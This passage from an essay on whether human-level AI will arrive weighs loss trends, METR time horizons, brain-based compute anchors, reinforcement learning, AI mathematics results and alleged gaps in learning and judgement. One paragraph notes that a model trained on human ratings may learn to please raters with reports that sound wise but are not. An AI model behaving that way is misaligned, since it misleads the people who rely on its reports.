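There is still a good reason to expect a connection. To give a high probability to the right number after "37 × 43 =", a model has to multiply, and to predict the next line of a proof, it has to follow the proof. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and takes the view that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

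Even so, a smooth fall in error can produce a sudden jump in ability. Suppose a task requires 100 correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time will complete the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per token it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who saw only the task scores would think the ability had appeared without any earlier progress. This is one reason researchers can forecast the loss of a model they haven't trained yet much better than its score on a particular test.

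### Ability rose while the error barely moved

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same body of unseen code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the probability the models gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

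The slow years fit poorly with the second step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet GPT-5.2 is far more capable. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, GPT-4 scored 126 and GPT-5.2 scored 153. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pre-training.

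A comparison of two OpenAI models supports this. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who helped establish loss as a measure and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

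The fast year is also hard to explain, because the capability indexes showed no matching break when the loss began to fall seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR, the testing organisation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains little from writing out its reasoning could have a much lower loss but only a slightly higher score.

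The break in the loss may not mark a lasting change. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries it is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated improvements at once. If so, the fast fall is a catch-up and will slow down. OpenAI's chart plots the losses against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see them plotted against training computation, which would be the proper test of a scaling law.

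The second step therefore needs rewording to include later training, which has recently contributed at least as much to ability as lower prediction error has. This makes the argument more complicated, because the best-established scaling law covers only prediction error. But the argument is also harder to refute, because progress continued for nearly three years while lower prediction error contributed very little.

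### Was software the bottleneck?

In 2010 Chalmers distrusted forecasts that extended the trend in computer speed, because he thought the bottleneck was software. The scaling laws are evidence against this view, because they describe how error falls when developers keep the method the same and add computation.

But o3 improved on GPT-4o largely because OpenAI changed the method, and a forecaster who looked only at chips would have missed that improvement. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computation more efficiently. On this evidence Chalmers was right that hardware alone was not enough, though he misjudged how useful hardware trends would be. Hardware and methods are also hard to separate, since researchers with more computers can try more ideas.

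### Thresholds taken from the brain

We can use a trend in computation to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if we know how much computation it requires. Some forecasters have based their estimate of that amount on the human brain.

Joe Carlsmith made the most careful estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods counts the spikes that synapses receive. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. If reproducing the effect of each one takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain's work requires 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. After comparing several methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. An emulation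 could need far more than 10^15, such as the 10^19 FLOP/s in Schons's estimate, because it has to copy how the brain works as well as what it does.

A single AI chip from 2022 does about 10^15 FLOP/s. Nobody thinks such a chip is as intelligent as a person, so the missing part must be the right software, which a neural network acquires through training. This is why Cotra's 2020 report focused on the computation needed to train the system rather than to run it.

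Cotra used six biological anchors, or reference points. The smallest is a human lifetime of learning, which takes 10^24 FLOP if a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s for about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years. The largest is the evolution anchor, at 10^41 FLOP. A third is based on the amount of information in the human genome. The other three assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and they differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback. A network that gets feedback on every word takes much less computation to train than one that has to wait a month for each result. Cotra weighted the anchors, added assumptions about cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets, and got a median date of about 2050 for AI that transforms the economy. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

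Developers have already passed the smallest anchor. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 20 times the lifetime figure, yet it scored 27 out of 100 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Cotra gave that anchor only 5% of the weight, so this is a small failure for the report as a whole, but it shows that training a model with more compute than such a threshold doesn't guarantee human-level AI.

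Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that Hans Moravec had made a similar calculation in 1988 and arrived at a date of about 2010. This is a strong objection to using the anchors to predict a date. It matters less for a claim about 2300, which depends on whether the requirement could be absurdly large. An anchor gives some reason to think it isn't, provided engineers can eventually learn to use computation about as well as biology does.

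### Scores and hours

It is better to measure ability directly, if possible. The two main attempts are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons.

A single test becomes less useful for comparing models as they approach full marks, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its general capability. This lets it place old, easy tests and new, hard ones on the same scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among models without that training. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points, 24 more than GPT-5, which was released 15 months earlier.

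The index ranks models against one another, so a score of 174 doesn't show how far a model is from an average adult. Lewis (2026) also argues in *General capability* that nobody has shown that points of AI capability are equal units in the way degrees Celsius are. A one-point gain may be a larger improvement at one part of the scale than at another, so a straight line on the chart could hide a slowdown or an acceleration in what models can do.

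METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure based on human performance, the 50% time horizon. It is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve of success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the model's speed. When a model with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it is usually several times faster than a person would be.

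The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

### From a day's work to a year's

If the trend continues, the time needed to reach a target horizon is the number of doublings from the present horizon multiplied by the doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times the present horizon of 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. A year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times the present horizon, or 6.2 doublings. The table also uses the two slower rates that METR (2026) calculated in January from earlier data.

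| Doubling time | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest estimate) | 9.5 | 22 |
| 4.3 months (models since 2023) | 11 | 27 |
| 6.5 months (models since 2019) | 17 | 40 |

If the latest trend continues, models would reach a work month in September 2027 and a work year in autumn 2028. On the slowest trend, they would reach a work year in early 2030.

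Errors in the starting point have little effect on the dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift every date in the first row by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the doubling time.

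It is less clear what a 2,000-hour horizon would mean. METR counts something as one task only if nobody can easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task. Few people do a task that takes a year and can't be divided. To measure such a horizon, METR would also have to pay someone for a year to do each task, so evaluators may be unable to check the forecast even if it is right.

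The comparison with people is also stricter than Chalmers's in one respect, because METR's testers average about five years of relevant experience and most adults couldn't do these tasks at all. On this kind of work, models have already passed the average human. The extrapolation is good evidence that models will soon handle much longer projects of the same kind, if the trend lasts. Whether that amounts to human-level AI depends on how well they do other kinds of work.

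### Work that no program can mark

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have answers that a program can check. Most jobs are messier, and METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, without months of background knowledge of the project. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons there start from very different levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

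Judgment seems to be one of the models' weaker areas. In one test for METR's November update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. An obvious explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answer. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

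Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published on AI's performance on work inside the companies. Extending the benchmark trend to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. The central estimate from OpenAI's data is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gap was a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Part of the gap could come from staff giving the models tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses.

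A ratio of 33 is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If horizons for real work double only once a year, getting from 12 minutes to 2,000 hours would take about 13 years. That would change a forecast for 2028 substantially but have little effect on a claim about 2300.

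### Why the line might bend

A trend can continue for decades and then stop. The official air speed record rose from about 200 kilometres an hour in 1913 to 3,530 in 1976, and nobody has beaten it since. METR says an exponential curve fits its data better than one that levels off, because there is no sign yet of a slowdown. But a curve that will level off looks exponential at first, so we can't predict from a good fit alone when the growth will end without knowing what produces it.

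Ord has suggested that a model may have a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by one horizon's length, as with radioactive decay, and halving the rate of mistakes would double the horizon. This would be encouraging, because engineers are good at reducing error rates.

METR's results fit this only loosely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its mistakes had been random, with an even chance of success on each attempt, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only about one task in 64. So GPT-5 seems to have lacked specific abilities that some tasks needed. A longer horizon may therefore depend on filling particular gaps, and researchers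 may not fill the last of them even if average performance improves smoothly.

The broader trend has a similar weakness. Epoch AI found that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined. Its best explanation is that reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved two to three times faster than other models. Much of the recent pace therefore came from one new method, and if that method stops producing gains, keeping up the pace will depend on someone finding another.

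A Stanford University panel thinks the older method of scaling is already reaching its limits. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, asks a group of experts to assess the field every five years. A panel of 12, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

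This is a good description of 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI's losses were nearly flat and reasoning models supplied most of the progress. It fits 2026 less well, and the panel itself warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Twelve days after the report appeared, Pachocki published losses that had been falling seven times faster since February. Cost has not stopped developers yet either, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing about fourfold a year. The panel may still be right about the next few years, particularly if gw is right that the fall in OpenAI's loss was a catch-up.

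Even if the panel is right, progress has continued by other methods. Smarter algorithms and more time to reason raised the scores while the loss stayed flat. The measured trends make it likely that machines will soon do very long projects whose results a program can check. They are weaker evidence about the rest of an adult's work, such as learning on the job what nobody has written down, because METR designs its tasks not to require that knowledge.

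## Test the argument from general learning, and the ideas that may be missing

A new employee doesn't know the unwritten parts of a job either, but picks them up within a few months. If a machine could learn as well as a person, its designers wouldn't have to supply that knowledge. The argument from general learning is:

1. People learn most of what they can do with their minds.
2. A simple learning method can produce many different abilities.
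3. Before long, we will be able to build a learner about as good as a person and give it rich enough conditions to learn in.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

The first step is true of skills like French and bookkeeping, but babies don't start from nothing. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) cites a 2017 list of what a humanlike learner must start with, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's minds. A machine would have to get these from its designers or from its training. Most of the dispute is about the third step, because critics think today's learning systems lack something a child has.

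### The child machine and the bitter lesson

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that thinks like an adult. He hoped the child program would be fairly easy to write, because he supposed that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". A teacher would reward or punish the machine, and a punishment would make it less likely to repeat what it had just done. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected people to try many child machines and keep the best, with the experimenter's judgment replacing natural selection.

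Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that designers should give AI systems the means to make discoveries rather than build in what people have already discovered. He drew on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers first built in what they knew about the subject. This helped for a while, but methods that relied on search and learning did better once computers were fast enough. All four fields have clear scores or plentiful examples, so their history is weaker evidence about work that has neither.

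In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, argued that learning from human writing was approaching its limits. They wanted machines to learn over months or years from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards such as exam results or a user's heart rate rather than a person's opinion of an answer. One example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated about 100 million more by trial and error.

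### Learning from reward, step by step

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and a program finds that two are correct. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then changes the weights in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × (the direction that makes the answer more likely)

The factor is +0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Over many thousands of problems, useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so they become more common, even though the method doesn't identify which steps in a correct answer were useful.

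If all eight answers are wrong, every factor is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but a model that succeeds one time in 10,000 has only a 0.08% chance. Learning from reward therefore needs a model that already has some ability, which pre-training on text provides.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, avoided this problem by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game. For any position, its neural network estimated the likely result and gave each legal move a probability. Before each move, AlphaZero examined about 800 continuations, concentrating on those the network rated most promising, and this search usually found better moves than the network alone. After the game, training adjusted the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and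 its estimates towards the actual result. The improved network then made later searches more effective.

After four hours of this, AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, one of the strongest programs at the time. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost six. AlphaZero mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same method, which is good evidence for the second step.

But AlphaZero had to learn each game separately, so a general method produced three systems that could each play only one game. It also played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take about 5,000 years at an hour each. A computer can simulate chess perfectly with very little computation, but nobody can simulate a sales meeting that way.

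### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest recent evidence comes from mathematics. In 2024, AI companies were still testing their models on grade-school problems, according to a thread that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad's problems require written proofs several pages long, and Scientific American reported that AI had failed at them "spectacularly" until that year. The model used no tools, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for the contest.

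Progress in research mathematics followed quickly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team that tried a system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. The system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and equalled it on 36. In February 2026, OpenAI tried a model on ten research-level problems with limited human supervision. At least five of the model's proofs were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, but experts rejected another that the company had been confident about.

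In September, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems on which the best score had been about 5% in July 2025. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* says that an internal OpenAI model settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems the same month, by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, have a fatal flaw.

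In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they contain 372 families of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which is roughly one family for every 11 problems. These were open research problems in many areas of mathematics, so that rate is not comparable to a low exam score. Nobody guided the model through the problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking.

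The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states that certain zeros of a function (points where the function equals zero) all lie on one line. If true, it would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026, a research version of Anthropic's model Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it raised the share of these zeros that mathematicians could prove to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis itself as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

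Three months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis. They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the reasoning.

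Forecasters had not expected this so soon. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasts on the site Metaculus put it in the 2040s as recently as July, and at about 2035 just before the announcement.

### Does success in mathematics generalise?

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it shows general intelligence. He points out that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and he doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The work also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over several years, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry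 Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

Claude did much more than fill in details, though Marcus is right that people deserve much of the credit. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge says that he found the right setting for combining two ideas and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An older method had proved a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis, but it used something like calculus, which doesn't work on whole numbers. The new proof replaces that ingredient with a long chain of transformations, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

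The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about tax. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's Olympiad team used general reinforcement learning methods instead of building a specialised system for mathematics.

His point about checking is much stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws a far more alarming conclusion from the proof, but he too expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test". He and Marcus disagree about how much of the world's work that covers. The boundary of what can be tested isn't completely fixed. The Olympiad proofs were in ordinary language, so no program could simply mark them, though a proof is still easier to judge than a marketing plan.

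Mathematics therefore supports the second step of the argument well. One kind of learner went from school problems to the most famous problem in mathematics in about two years, and some of its ideas surprised experts. Mathematics is much weaker evidence for the third step, because an average adult can't prove the Riemann hypothesis but can learn a colleague's preferences from a few meetings.

### What researchers thought was missing

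In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In the survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

This is a substantial majority, but the respondents were judging only one method. Someone who expected a better method to be found by 2040 would have given the same answer as someone who thought human-level AI impossible. The survey also came before the Olympiad result. It is unclear whether "current approaches" included long training by reward, which was new then and has since produced much of the progress.

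Some of the best-known critics of language models are trying to build alternatives. Yann LeCun left Meta to found a company that works on models of the physical world. François Chollet co-founded a laboratory that combines learning with automatic program-writing, and Sutton has joined a company working on general learners. If one of them is right about what is missing, his research could supply it.

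Bakshi goes further and argues that no single advance can be enough for general intelligence. He lists 23 constraints on it, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and claims that none reduces to the others. For example, an agent that took part in legal life would need to have obligations, and no description of its computations would explain what it means to have one.

Even if that is right, one process could still satisfy all the constraints. Nobody can define money in terms of physics, because coins, cheques and database entries share no physical property that makes them money, yet physical processes produce all of them. Children likewise use the same brain to learn to speak, bargain and keep promises, so explanations at different levels don't imply that a machine needs a separate method for each level.

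### Learning after deployment

Sutton's main complaint is that language models stop learning when their training ends. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they don't learn from ordinary use the way people and animals learn from experience throughout their lives. The clearest published measurement of this gap is GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

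One reply is that a model can keep notes. Several models can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words. If an office worker reads, hears and says 30,000 words a day, that is enough for 25 days of work. A model could reread the whole record before each task and summarise it when it grew too long.

Notes work well for facts, such as a client's deadline. They work less well for skills, just as a person can't learn the violin only by reading notes from past lessons. Skills probably require changes to the weights, and training on new material tends to damage a network's existing abilities. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. Developers limit it by mixing old material with the new, which is expensive but works well enough for them to update their models regularly.

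A company could in principle retrain its model every night on the day's work. Doing so for every customer would be expensive and would make the model harder to test for safety, but the more fundamental problem is that one day's work contains very few examples of any one thing.

### Learning from few examples

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed judging intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Language models initially look inefficient by this standard. A common estimate is that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while the language model Chinchilla was trained on about 10,000 times as much text.

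Chollet designed puzzles called ARC to measure the gap. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, although it had trained on some of the public example puzzles. Chollet's team released a harder version in March 2025, and the best models at first scored in the low single digits. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 50%.

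A third version, released in March 2026, puts the player in unfamiliar video games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and how to reach it. People could solve all the games, but the leading models scored below 1% at launch. Scores on the first two versions also started near zero, so a low score at launch is weak evidence of a lasting gap. But it does show that models that did well on the earlier puzzles still lacked the general ability Chollet meant to measure.

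Defenders of current methods reply that the comparison with a child is unfair. A child's brain already contains the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so pre-training has to replace both evolution and childhood. Once trained, a model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Developers also need to do the slow part only once, because they can copy the finished model. This is a good reply to the objection that models need so much initial training, provided the text doesn't run out. It doesn't show that a model can learn a job unlike anything in its training data.

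### Models of the physical world

LeCun thinks that predicting text will never give a machine common sense about the physical world. In talks, he compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for a total of 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes alone. A large model trains on nearly the same amount of text (30 trillion tokens at about three bytes each), which a person would need many thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that machines should learn mainly from video and other sensory data, by predicting an abstract summary of what will happen in a scene instead of every pixel.

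Counting bytes probably exaggerates the point, because most of what reaches the eye is repetitive. People blind from birth also develop normal intelligence without any visual data. But they still have touch, hearing and bodies that move, so their example doesn't show that text is enough.

In June 2025, LeCun's former colleagues at Meta published IntPhys 2, a test that uses videos of possible events and impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People judged 85% to 95% of the videos correctly, while the models did little better than chance. A few months later, GPT-5 scored four out of ten for visual processing on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Both results are more than a year old, and models have improved greatly at other tasks since.

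This gap matters less for the equivalence premise than for robotics. Much desk work involves no objects beyond a screen and a keyboard, but some of it requires physical common sense. For example, someone who plans an office move has to know that a tall cabinet won't go round a tight corner. Machine learning isn't limited to text, and LeCun himself proposes applying it to video.

### Judgement on open-ended tasks

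The most serious gap is in work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They hold this view even though they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly.

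Two pieces of evidence support them. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by models was useful, and Naam estimates that horizons for real work inside OpenAI are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. Training that relies on automatic checks would produce such a gap between benchmarks and real work, because some real work is hard to check automatically. For example, the only test of a business strategy may be how the company is doing two years later.

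The slow feedback is a problem for people too. A manager who sees the results of five major decisions a year will see 200 in a 40-year career, many of them affected by luck. A machine might do better because copies of it can share what they learn. If 10,000 copies each made one such decision, developers could train the next version on 10,000 results after two years, far more than any manager sees, though they would still have to work out which decisions caused which results.

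Developers can also train on human ratings, which don't take two years to arrive, but the model may learn to please the rater. A report that sounds wise is easier to produce than one that is wise, and raters who can't tell the difference will reward both. Training on ratings can therefore bring a model up to the level of its raters more easily than beyond it. That may be enough for the equivalence premise, which requires only an average adult's judgement.

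### Gaps that closed, and one that didn't

Critics have called other gaps fundamental before. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue closed the gap in chess in 1997 without being generally intelligent.

Something similar happened with common sense. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing it with pairs of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say what is too big, and changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. These questions seemed to require real knowledge of the world, and early programs did little better than guessing. By 2019, a language model answered about 90% of them correctly. Researchers then found that it still made mistakes no person would make about everyday situations.

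The problem of models making things up has lasted much longer. Users have complained about it since the first large language models, and GPT-5 still did it in 2025, despite its full marks in mathematics. Predictions that a gap will never close have a poor record, but part of the original problem has often remained after models closed the gap on a test. Critics tend to choose tests with clear answers because those are easy to publish, and developers are good at improving models' results on that kind of test.

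### Can AI find the missing ideas?

If human-level AI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, AI systems can now help look for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusions about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. METR also cited its own research on how poorly people estimate such things. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

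In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers speed up. The assessment is much better evidence than a staff survey, but outsiders can't check the most important part.

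Faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't show that AI can find a missing idea. Research includes choosing what to try, which takes judgement that models may lack. In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa about Anthropic's coding output, one commenter reported that AI let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones "about as often as before".

Suppose that finding the idea would take people 100 years, half of it spent on experiments and half on deciding what to try. If AI doubled the speed of the experiments, the search would take 75 years, and if it made them instantaneous, 50. To shorten the search further, AI would have to help decide what to try. The Riemann proof suggests that it sometimes can, since Claude proposed a central idea, but in that case a computer could check whether the idea worked.

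Because the claim is about 2300, even a modest speedup in the search for missing ideas matters. If a necessary idea would take 400 years to find, the premise would be false, but doubling the speed of the whole search would cut that to 200 years, in time for 2300. A critic who says that no human will ever think of the right idea also has to explain why no AI system will, because Chalmers's premise covers what intelligent systems can do, human or not.

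### How to tell a lasting gap from a delay

A low score on one test is weak evidence of how long a gap will last. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years of release. They recommend tests that get new questions every month and tests that developers never see. Researchers could use such tests to track whether each gap shrinks as models get more experience, more computation and better methods.

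| Alleged gap | What to measure | Sign that it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Learning after deployment | How much a model's work improves between its first and third months in a job, compared with a new employee's | It doesn't improve, even with retraining every night |
| Learning from few examples | How many attempts a model needs to learn an unfamiliar game | The number stops falling from one generation of models to the next |
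| Models of the physical world | How well a model predicts what happens next in new videos | Ten times more video in training makes no difference |
| Judgement on open-ended tasks | How many of a model's proposals experts still think were good a year later | Training on thousands of past results doesn't improve the next proposals |

A year or two without improvement would not be enough to reject the argument from general learning, since neural networks went through a much longer slump before 2012. The evidence against the argument would be stronger if there were no improvement through several changes of method while spending stayed high. It would be stronger still if someone could explain why every learning method had the same weakness.

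Even then, the premise might be true. A child learns while doing a task, needs few examples, and develops physical common sense and reasonable judgement, so the human brain must contain whatever current machines are missing. If researchers never worked out what that was, they could still try to copy it by emulating a brain.

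## Examine the arguments that human-level AI is impossible

Copying a brain can serve as a fallback only if a machine can have whatever the brain has and people can find out how to build such a machine. Several philosophers and scientists deny one or the other. If any of them is right, people lack the capacity to build human-level AI, and no amount of money, peace or effort will produce it by 2300.

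### What Gödel's theorem leaves out

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, it would contradict itself. So a consistent system can't prove the sentence, which makes the sentence true.

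The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument:

1. The mathematical statements a computer can establish are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no computer of this kind is equivalent to a person.

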